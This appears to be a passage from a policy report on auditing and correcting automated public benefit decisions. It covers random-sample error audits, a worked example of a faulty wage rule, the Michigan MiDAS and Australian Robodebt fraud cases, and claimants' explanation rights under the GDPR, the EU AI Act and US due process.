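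The invented agency could combine the two approaches. Officials who do not work on the queue would re-decide the 600 cases, and an outside body would re-decide 60 of them without seeing the results. If the outside body found errors at three times the rate, as the German audit courts' findings suggest it might, the agency would know its own estimate of the error rate was too low. The outside body should also draw the random numbers, after the agency has sent it the hash of that week's log, so that nobody can alter a case's record once it is in the sample.

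### The case for a legal duty to measure error

American federal rules require monitoring but let agencies choose the method. White House memorandum M-25-21 requires periodic human review and continued testing and validation of models, including in real-world conditions. It sets no sample size and does not require random selection, so an agency could reread a few dozen flagged cases each year and report that it had reviewed the system.

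The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies with large caseloads consider whether AI tools can help quality assurance staff identify potential errors (Recommendation 2021-10, as quoted by Magesh and colleagues). Such tools could make audits more productive by pointing to suspicious cases. But these cases, like flagged cases, are not a random sample, so an agency can use them to find and correct errors but still needs randomly selected cases to estimate how many errors there are.

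Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies already have a constitutional reason to measure their error rates. The Constitution forbids the government to take away property, including benefits a person already receives, without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is owed depends on three factors: what the person stands to lose; how likely the current procedure is to produce a wrongful loss, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk; and how much those safeguards would burden the government. An agency needs an error rate to assess the second factor, so an agency that introduces software without measuring its errors cannot know whether it is giving people due process.

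Individual appeals and lawsuits rarely reveal an error rate. After Michigan's unemployment software falsely accused people of fraud, a federal case reached the appeals court with only four plaintiffs and depended largely on the notices they had received. The court did not have to examine how the software worked or why the state had adopted it. But courts can order agencies to measure their performance. In a 2024 case about food assistance in Missouri, a judge ordered the state to report its call waiting times and the share of refusals it issued because applicants had not completed an interview.

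Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no existing law explicitly states a duty to evaluate, and that courts are wary of prescribing methods to agencies. They also take seriously the complaint that such a duty would apply to AI but not to the officials it replaces. In 2023, 45% of refusals in the American food assistance programme were wrong or procedurally defective, and a rule that required accuracy testing only for new software could keep a bad system in place. They therefore propose measuring the existing process as well, wherever possible.

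This advice matters for the invented agency because its 2% error rate means little without a comparison. The software adds about 900 errors a year if officials would get 1% of the unflagged cases wrong, but prevents about 1,800 if they would get 4% wrong. Before the launch, the agency could have estimated its officials' error rate by auditing 400 of their decisions in the same way.

### The cost of checking correct decisions

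Of the 400 unflagged decisions in the audit, 392 were correct. Officials spent 196 hours confirming those 392, at half an hour each, while claimants waited in the queue. A manager could fairly ask why the officials did not check doubtful cases instead.

Auditors need to count the correct decisions in a random sample as well as the errors, because the error rate depends on both. If an agency makes about 90,000 unflagged decisions a year, eight errors in a sample of 400 imply about 1,800 errors a year, while eight in a sample of 4,000 imply about 180. The agency would respond to those numbers very differently. It should also do some targeted searches of the most suspicious unflagged cases, which might find 20 errors in the same time, but it couldn't use those results to estimate how many errors remained.

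The effort put into an audit should still be proportionate to what the software does. Ho and colleagues would accept basic accuracy tests and occasional random spot checks for software that only digitises documents, and reserve the most demanding evaluation for systems that decide cases automatically. A small agency whose software only sorts letters does not need to recheck a sample of 753.

For benefit decisions, the audit is worth the money. Auditing the invented agency's 600 cases at 20 pounds each costs 12,000 pounds a year. Suppose 3 of the 8 errors in unflagged cases involved holiday pay. That suggests about 675 such errors a year, although with only three cases the true number could be anywhere from 140 to nearly 2,000. At 400 pounds per wrong decision, even 140 errors cost 56,000 pounds, so correcting the holiday pay rule would save more than four times the cost of the audit.

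## What agencies do when an audit finds errors

An official could correct the eight wrong unflagged decisions from the hypothetical agency's audit within an afternoon. The agency also has to decide what to do about similar mistakes in claims nobody has checked.

### Five responses

The mildest response is to correct the case. An official recalculates the award, pays any arrears and records the correction in the log. That is enough if the cause was a mistake in a single file, such as a mistyped wage.

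A change of threshold would do little here, because six of the eight errors had scores of 0.97 or above.

Fixing the data or the rule deals with the cause of the errors. The agency could, for example, take wages from payslips whenever they disagree with the tax record. Before installing the new version, the agency should test it on the 600 audited cases, because the right answers to those are known and a correction can easily introduce a new mistake.

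If the fault is serious and nobody yet knows the cause, the agency may have to suspend automatic decisions. Suspending all of them would send another 360 claims a day to officials and require about 27 more staff. Suspending only automatic refusals would send another 90 claims a day and require about seven more staff. If the software also collects debts, the agency can pause collection at once, since that takes hardly any staff time.

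The most far-reaching response is to search past decisions for the same error. Fixing the rule helps only future applicants, while a search finds people the agency has already refused, some of whom may since have borrowed money or lost their homes. A search can lead to a large bill, which gives managers a reason to fix the rule without looking for past cases.

### One faulty rule and 1,200 claims

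On Monday 3 August 2026, the invented agency installs version 5.1 of the rule that converts monthly wages into weekly ones. Version 5.0 multiplied the monthly wage by 12 and divided the result by 52. Version 5.1 divides the monthly wage by 4, as if every month had four weeks. An applicant who earns 1,750 pounds a month earns about 404 pounds a week, which is under the limit of 420, but version 5.1 calculates 437.50 and the software refuses the claim.

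The new version triggers an extra audit, and 20 of the 100 decisions in it turn out to be wrong. The agency withdraws version 5.1 on the evening of Friday 14 August, replaces it with a corrected version 5.2, and searches the log for everyone affected:

| Search step | Log field | Claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Decided between 3 and 14 August | Times | 4,000 |
| Calculated with version 5.1 | Rule version | 3,700 |
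| Included a monthly wage | Input data | 1,200 |
| No official had recalculated the income | Reason for the flag; official's reasons | 1,150 |
| Result changes under version 5.2 | Input data, run again | 790 |

Selecting claims by date alone would have included 300 claims that started before the change and stayed on version 5.0. Officials had reviewed 120 of the 1,200 affected claims, but they recalculated the income only in the 50 that the system had flagged for a doubtful income. The system had flagged the other 70 for unrelated reasons, such as a missing tenancy agreement, and officials had left the income unchanged. If the agency had ignored the reason for the flag and assumed that every reviewed claim was correct, it would have missed those 70.

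Of the final 790 claims, 140 were wrongly refused and 650 were awarded too little. The agency can have an official check the 140 refusals first, at 20 pounds each, or 2,800 pounds in total. Without a record of the rule version and the inputs, it would have to reopen all 4,000 files, which would cost 80,000 pounds.

A fault in a machine-learning model is harder to trace. A retrained model will give different outputs for many old claims, and some of the new outputs will be worse. The agency can use the differences to decide which claims to reopen, but an official still has to work out the right answer for each one.

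### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

Michigan had to search its past decisions on a much larger scale. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how the system worked.

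MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. A roofer might earn $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose the job and draw benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would count $300 in wages for each week, so the roofer would seem to have worked while claiming benefits.

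The system then sent the person a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. It issued a fraud finding against anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason, even if they had denied intentionally giving false information. It did the same to anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS checked claims going back six years, so some questionnaires went to people who had stopped claiming long before and had moved house or no longer checked their online accounts.

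People had 30 days to appeal a finding. The state then demanded the benefits back with interest of 1% a month and a penalty of up to four times the amount. If they did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

Staff could take most of these steps, but they followed the same decision trees as the software. According to a separate ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a consulting firm had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. The firm also wanted a manager to approve any disagreement with the software, and complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud.

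MiDAS recorded who performed each step, using the word "batch" for steps performed by the software. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the record had "batch" beside the decisive steps, which took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the agency's head of policy testified to having unsuccessfully recommended against the decision trees. The director had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, the director still disputed the federal government's view that software was not allowed to make such findings. The US Department of Labor formally found violations of federal law that November.

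### Which cases the 93% covers

Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93%, with either "over 20,000" or "nearly 40,000" people wrongly accused. These numbers come from different stages of the state's review.

The 93% comes from the first stage, which covered 22,427 cases, as FOX 17 (2016) reported. The state reversed 20,965 of those findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), so "over 20,000" is a number of cases rather than people. The software alone had decided all of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state then extended the review to cases in which staff had taken part. It published the final results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

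| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first stage | 22,427 | 93% |
| Software alone, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases without an appeal | 62,784 | 70% |

The last row implies about 44,000 reversed findings. If the final total includes the first stage, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining software-only cases, so the 93% rate does not apply to MiDAS as a whole.

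The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reports that the state reversed findings against "nearly 40,000" residents. It implies that all of them received a share of $20.8 million in refunds, which is doubtful. In interim figures from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), only 13% of reversals led to a refund, because the agency had often not collected anything. The 2017 release uses "about 40,000" for everyone whose case was then under review, whether or not the state had wronged them. The finished review covered 49,910 people.

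The agency also told the federal court that only about 14.8% of the findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". In its final count, software alone accounted for 64% of the cases without an appeal. The lower figure may cover only cases in which no person took any step, but the court noted that the parties used that term inconsistently.

The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding based on an unanswered questionnaire. The 93% therefore measures how often the state could not support an accusation of fraud. Such errors are still serious because the penalty is four times the debt.

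The 44% figure is more useful to an agency that relies on case review, because it covers cases that investigators had worked on. The state still withdrew almost half of those accusations. In the interim figures for cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals resulted from wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. Investigators who accepted the averages had little chance of noticing the mistake.

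### The 2017 settlement and the *Bauserman* ruling

In April 2015, before the state switched off the automatic findings, a group of claimants sued in federal court in *Zynda v. Arwood*. In a February 2017 settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection based on the automated findings and to review them. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency also promised to send findings by post as well as email, ask employers for weekly wage figures, and delay collection while an appeal was pending. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

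A refund returns the money the state took but does not compensate people for a bankruptcy or months of hardship. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court decided whether people could sue the state for such losses. The agency had demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. In September, it declared its findings void and returned the money.

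The court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied here. The ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy, because the plaintiffs were challenging the seizure of property without a fair procedure rather than the size of a benefit. Two of the dissenting judges argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and the third objected that nobody had asked the court to replace its earlier test.

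After the ruling, the plaintiffs still had to prove that the state had violated their rights. The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

### Robodebt and the appeals the department lost

Australian officials kept using a similar method for about three years after a tribunal began rejecting it. The Robodebt scheme, which the Department of Human Services started in 2015, looked for overpaid welfare benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and averaged it over the year's fortnights. A student who earned nothing until January and then started a full-time job would seem to have earned money all year, including while on benefits. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*,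 the report of a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that this use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

In 2014, the department received legal advice that the method would be unlawful. From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. By the end of 2016, the scheme was also facing heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator.

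The department neither appealed these rulings nor changed its method. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By accepting each defeat, the department avoided publicity and could keep sending the same kind of debt notice to people who did not appeal.

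*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry that its 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is fewer than one decision per person per week. The manager had also not read the 2014 legal advice. If the department had recorded the rule at issue in each lost appeal, it could have counted its losses over income averaging without anyone reading the decisions. But better records would not have been enough, because the robodebt scheme continued even though some officials already knew of the legal doubts.

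Robodebt's safeguards for vulnerable people also failed. The department was supposed to exclude some of them or give them extra help, based on markers in their files. It applied the markers inconsistently, and they often lapsed, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains. An agency that flags vulnerable applicants for review should therefore log when each flag expires and who let it expire.

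In November 2019, the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that year. The scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion.

An agency could guard against this by adopting a rule before it loses its first case. The rule would require the agency, when a tribunal rejects a method, either to appeal within a fixed time or to stop using it for everyone and then search the log for earlier decisions that relied on it.

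### Australia's reforms up to late 2026

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Several are meant to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions.

A general law on automated decisions has taken longer. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it (NACC, 2026). *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (Chaney, 2026) responded by calling for binding rules on transparency, safeguards and oversight. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create such rules on 7 September.

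According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks legislation, the bill would require federal agencies to assess the risks of automation and explain automated decisions to the people affected. It would also generally prohibit agencies from automating decisions that call for an official's discretion. Wright (2026), in *No more Robodebt*, adds that the bill would provide rights of review as automation spreads in aged care and disability services. The bill was introduced for its second reading, with no recorded vote. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely pass without the government's support.

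The government has its own plans to regulate automated decision-making, under the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Parliament moved much faster on a narrower law, which eases payments under a further Robodebt settlement and passed in eight days in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

### The duty to suspend in the EU AI Act

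From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act will take part of this choice away from agencies that use high-risk systems. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the duties increase with the seriousness of the problem:

- A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information to the provider.
- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use.
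- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

"Risk" here is a technical term for possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. An ordinary error rate of 2% would probably not qualify, but a model that wrongly refused members of one ethnic group far more often than others probably would. Police and other law enforcement bodies do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

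Under the second duty, the deployer must suspend "the use of that system", with no express option of stopping only the refusals. For the invented agency, this could mean finding 27 officials at short notice, so its managers would have a motive to decide that the evidence did not yet amount to a risk. The agency could make that harder by specifying in writing, for example, that six wrong decisions in an extra audit of 100 require a formal assessment within two days, and by logging who made the assessment.

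Article 26(5) is about the system's future use. It doesn't require the agency to search past decisions, compensate anyone or publish what it found. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so the article might not have applied to Robodebt or to MiDAS, which the federal court described as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

### Who pays, and who has to apply

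Michigan paid the refunds from the state's unemployment trust fund and a fund of penalties and interest, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Employers finance the trust fund through a payroll tax, so they bore part of the cost of the agency's mistake. The legislature provided the $20 million for the later settlement, according to MIRS's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

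About a third of the settlement, $6.6 million, went to lawyers, according to WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. Another $5.2 million covered claimants' financial losses. The claimants shared $3 million equally, or about $936 each, and some received extra for hardship.

Making individuals or suppliers pay is harder. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims in the *Cahoo* case because existing law had not clearly prohibited the procedures at issue (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). Claims against two contractors were still pending. The contractors argued that the agency had controlled the decision trees, and agency witnesses agreed. An agency's software contracts should therefore state who pays for a search if the supplier's code is at fault.

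For its review, the Michigan agency looked for the cases itself and reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. But people had to collect their refunds, and in early 2019 about 500 still had not. If 13% of the nearly 40,000 people were owed money, that was roughly one in ten of those owed.

The settlement required people to submit a claim form by 14 April 2023. Only 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people (39%) did so, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. The eligible group was already much smaller than the number of people accused, because an earlier ruling had excluded anyone whose first loss came before 9 March 2015. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to favour a search by the agency whenever its log makes one possible.

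An agency that finds a wrongly decided case may still be unable to reach the person affected. When Michigan reconsidered Mendyk's case and mailed a new decision in October 2016, the letter came back as undeliverable, as earlier ones had. The invented agency should pay the 650 people whose awards were too small without waiting for them to apply, since it is already sending them money. It may have lost touch with some of the 140 people it refused, so it should also try phone numbers and more recent addresses, and log each attempt.

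SBS reported that Australia's royal commission rejected a compensation scheme for Robodebt as too complex to set up, and recommended higher welfare payments instead. Higher payments would spare victims from proving their losses, but they would go to many people Robodebt never affected and miss victims who no longer receive benefits.

### Whether agencies publish what they find

Michigan published its reversal rates and, in the interim release, the reasons for the reversals. Its categories changed between announcements, which is partly why incorrect totals still circulate alongside the 93% figure. In Australia, the tribunal rulings against Robodebt stayed out of public view for years. In March 2026, Chaney was still calling for the release of a sealed chapter of the royal commission's report.

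An agency that audits 600 cases and publishes a 2% error rate will look worse than one that audits nothing, so its managers may conclude that it is safer not to audit. Requiring all agencies by law to publish their audit results would remove much of that disadvantage. Publishing the details of a fault might also help people cheat, but an agency can usually withhold those details until it has fixed the rule.

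A useful notice about the faulty wage rule would fit on one page. It would give the dates and version number, the 1,200 claims affected and the 790 that changed, how many of those claimants the agency had reached, and a phone number for anyone paid monthly who had not heard from the agency.

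## How people affected use the records to understand and challenge decisions

The hospital cleaner whose claim had a score of 0.88 got housing benefit because an official opened the second employer's letter. Suppose instead that the official had opened only the tax record, seen wages of 435 pounds a week and upheld the refusal within a minute. The cleaner would then have to find the mistake and persuade somebody to correct it.

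### From the refusal letter to the tribunal

The agency's letter of 5 March lists the cleaner's income as 435 pounds a week, above the limit of 420. The cleaner earns 330 pounds and does not know where the other 105 came from. On 12 March the cleaner asks for reasons. The agency replies that it added the wages from a second job, but the cleaner left that job in January.

The cleaner also asks for a copy of the decision record. It shows that the official opened the tax record at 10:32, decided at 10:33 and never opened the employer's letter. The cleaner can now argue both that the agency got the income wrong and that it ignored relevant evidence it already had.

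Under the GDPR, an organisation has one month to answer a request for personal data, and up to two more if the request is complex. The cleaner might therefore not receive the record until 12 April, a week after the ordinary appeal deadline, and should appeal first and send the record later. An agency could avoid this problem by enclosing a short extract from the record with every refusal.

A different official carries out the internal review and also upholds the refusal, because the employer's letter came without a final payslip. The cleaner appeals to a tribunal, which accepts the letter on 7 September. The agency owes 27 weeks of benefit, or 1,944 pounds. If it logged the cleaner's first phone call on 23 February, it owes another week.

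| Step | Log fields needed | What happens if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter | Final outcome; notice sent | The agency cannot show what it told the cleaner or when the time for an appeal began |
| Request for reasons | Reasons; input data and source | An official has to make up reasons afterwards, and the cleaner may never learn about the second wage |
| Access to the record | Evidence seen; score, threshold and reason for the flag | The cleaner cannot show that the official overlooked the letter, or find out why the claim needed a review |
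| Internal review | Reviewer; model and rule versions | The same official might get the case again, or the reviewer might apply April's income limit to a March claim |
| Appeal | Input data as they stood on 2 March; later corrections | If the tax office has since deleted the second job, the tribunal cannot tell where the 435 pounds came from |

The score is of little use to the cleaner. The two wages and the list of opened documents are far more useful, and both are easy to understand.

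### What the EU court requires in an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret. It told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that CK's credit was very good.

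In October 2019, an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but decided that the company had done enough, so CK had to go to court again. The EU court answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won. By then, an agency that deleted its log after six months would no longer have had the records it needed to explain its decision.

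The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU court held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the organisation must provide the explanation even if the system is complicated.

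An expert in Vienna had proposed giving CK the mathematical formula, the value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The EU court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since most people could not understand them. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much different data would have changed the result.

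For the cleaner, such a statement could say that the software would have proposed an award if the income had been 15 pounds lower. This is accurate but does not reveal the mistake. A much more useful statement would be that the software would have proposed an award if the 105 pounds from the second employer had not been counted. To give either explanation reliably, the agency needs the logged inputs and the version of the software it used in March, because a general description of the current model might not match that version.

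### Which rights cover flagged cases

Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this explanation only for solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. The applicant whom the software refused with a score of 0.97 is clearly entitled to it. The cleaner's right depends on whether the one-minute review counts as real human involvement. A December 2023 EU court ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA could help the cleaner, because it treats a score as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

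The UK's Article 22C makes a similar distinction. *Rights of the data subject* requires safeguards for solely automated decisions, which the 0.97 applicant could use in turn. The agency must give the applicant information about the decision, which should reveal that no official was involved. The applicant can then point out that the tax record includes holiday pay, ask an official to look at the payslips, and contest the result. The article does not explicitly require the agency to explain the decision's logic, though the government can add safeguards by regulation. British courts may take the EU court's 2025 ruling into account, but it does not bind them.

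The cleaner gets none of these safeguards if the agency can describe the review as meaningful. A claimant can therefore have weaker data protection rights when the software produces a low-confidence result than when it refuses the claim with high confidence. The cleaner's best evidence that the review was not meaningful is the log entry showing that the official opened one document and decided a minute later.

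The EU AI Act covers the cleaner's situation better. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems in Annex III, so an official's involvement does not remove it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

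| Right | Flagged claim with a genuine review | Unflagged claim | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, ordinary access | Yes | Yes | A copy of their personal data |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Not guaranteed | Yes | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No | Yes | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
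| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for most high-risk systems | Only as far as other EU law does not provide the right | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already has an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. This criticism is fair for unflagged claims. But where an official has genuinely reviewed a claim, the GDPR may not guarantee an explanation, and Article 86 could give the claimant a right to one.

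### Does the AI Act promise explanations without records?

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) argues that people already have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, but that nobody has to keep the records needed to provide one. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the Act's logging and technical documentation duties do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

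Mahale expects the problem to continue after that date because Article 12 does not specify what most logs must contain. Providers must document how a system's components fit together in general, but not how they worked together in one person's case. The Commission's request for a European logging standard does not fill this gap, since it only asks the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12. Providers must keep the general description for ten years, while the minimum for logs is six months.

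The dates are correct. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. The gap is even wider than Mahale suggests, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also starts in December 2027. Article 26(11), on the European Commission's page, places that duty on deployers. Until it starts, people may not know they have anything to ask about.

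However, it is doubtful whether Article 86 has much practical force yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex also postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the Act's transition period for public authorities' existing systems runs until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. An agency could therefore plausibly argue that it owes no one an Article 86 explanation until then. A claimant could reply, also plausibly, that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that the transition period is meant to spare operators from redesigning products, not to delay individual rights.

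Mahale also overstates the problem in writing that nobody currently has to keep a record that could support an explanation. The paper does not analyse the GDPR, which requires organisations to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully. An agency could hardly do this, or explain the procedure it "actually applied", without some record of the case. Article 86 itself requires fairly little. In the cleaner's case, the agency could answer that the software proposed a refusal because of two wages and that an official upheld it after checking the tax record.

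The argument is stronger for AI agents that search files, call other programs and combine the results. Mahale shows this with an invented chain of four steps, two of which have no influence on the result. If a step's influence is measured by rerunning it and every later step, the useless first step seems exactly as influential as the decisive second one, because rerunning the first also reruns the second, which can change the result. Reusing the original random numbers for the later steps fixes this, but only if the system logged them. Even then, the decisive step seems to have no effect in about one run in ten. Mahale tested the method on invented examples rather than a real agency's system, but an agency that buys such an agent should not assume that a list of the agent's actions will explain a refusal.

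### American due process and the Houston teachers

In the United States, claimants can rely on the constitutional right to due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case that established the three-factor test for due process, George Eldridge argued that the government owed people a hearing before it stopped their benefits. He had lost his disability payments in 1972 after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports.

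The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. It considered the risk of error low enough because disability decisions relied mainly on doctors' written reports, and Eldridge could have a full hearing afterwards and receive arrears. The court also gave weight to representatives' access to everything the agency had relied on. Before stopping payments, the agency also told people its provisional conclusion and reasons, summarised the main evidence and let them respond. An agency that withholds its inputs and reasons would find it harder to use *Mathews* to defend holding a hearing only after its decision takes effect.

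We can apply the test roughly to the invented agency if we suppose it is American and wants to stop a benefit the cleaner already receives. The cleaner would go without 1,944 pounds until the tribunal decides. About 2% of reviewed decisions are wrong. If an extract from the record let claimants get one in five of those mistakes corrected at once, it would spare them an average of about 8 pounds per case, so an extract that costs 2 pounds to print and post would be worth sending. Courts weigh the three factors without calculating them this way, but the example shows why disclosure is an easier safeguard to demand than a hearing for everybody.

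Teachers in Houston, Texas, used the same right to challenge a scoring system. Their school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its code secret, and the district did not check the scores. An expert for the teachers got limited access to the code but could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

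In May 2017, a federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge rejected their separate claim that the system was too irrational to be lawful. The case settled that October before reaching trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

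A complete file on one teacher would not have solved this problem, because each score depended on data about other people. An independent person also needed to be able to rerun the calculation. The cleaner's claim is easier to check because it only requires adding 330 and 105.

### Telling people about the flag and the score

In *How we assess claims*, ACC told claimants in August 2020 that their claim information would show a score for each injury. It described the score as the probability that a person assessing the claim would accept it. ACC staff still decide flagged claims without seeing the scores, which keeps their judgment independent.

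ACC rightly does not define the score as the probability that the law entitles the person to cover. But a claimant with a score of 60% still cannot tell whether the score reflects the diagnosis, a late claim or the clinic's record. A score could also do harm at an agency whose software proposes refusals. If the cleaner read that the refusal had a confidence score of 88%, an appeal might seem hopeless, although about 12 in 100 outputs with that score are wrong.

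The agency should tell people when their case was flagged and what made it doubtful, and give them the score if they ask. In its letter to the cleaner, the agency could explain that the software had low confidence in the income and counted wages from two employers, and ask whether either figure is wrong. People whose cases were not flagged need to know that no official has read their application, which gives them a better reason to check the decision than a score of 0.97 does.

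Canada's immigration department has published a good deal about its visa triage, but applicants find out little about their own files. *Is This Not Enough?*, by Das, Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Toronto (2026), compares the official account with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The researchers analysed the department's impact assessment, an outside review of the software, and 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration. A program sorted the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely examined the three specific to visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160.

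The official documents describe the system as easy to interpret, and the department had decided against more complex models because they would be harder to explain. However, only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk require a detailed written answer, and the assessment contains little about which facts affect the sorting. Applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's cases. They asked how much money was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up and how long others had waited. One said that a friend with 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour stopover was denied a transit visa because of insufficient funds.

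Das and colleagues call this difference an "epistemic asymmetry" because the department can examine how the system decides, but applicants cannot. They identify two more asymmetries. Applicants believe that their nationality and where they apply from affect how the department treats them, while the official documents present the process as uniform. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate, but delays can make people lose a job offer or go without their parents' help after a birth.

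The study is good evidence of what applicants find confusing, but not of how the software treated them. The posts come from people who chose to write on Reddit, and the study does not present them as representative. Applicants also rarely mentioned the software. It cannot refuse anyone, so an officer made the decision about the transit visa. A specific reason from that officer would have explained the refusal, but a note in the file about triage would not have.

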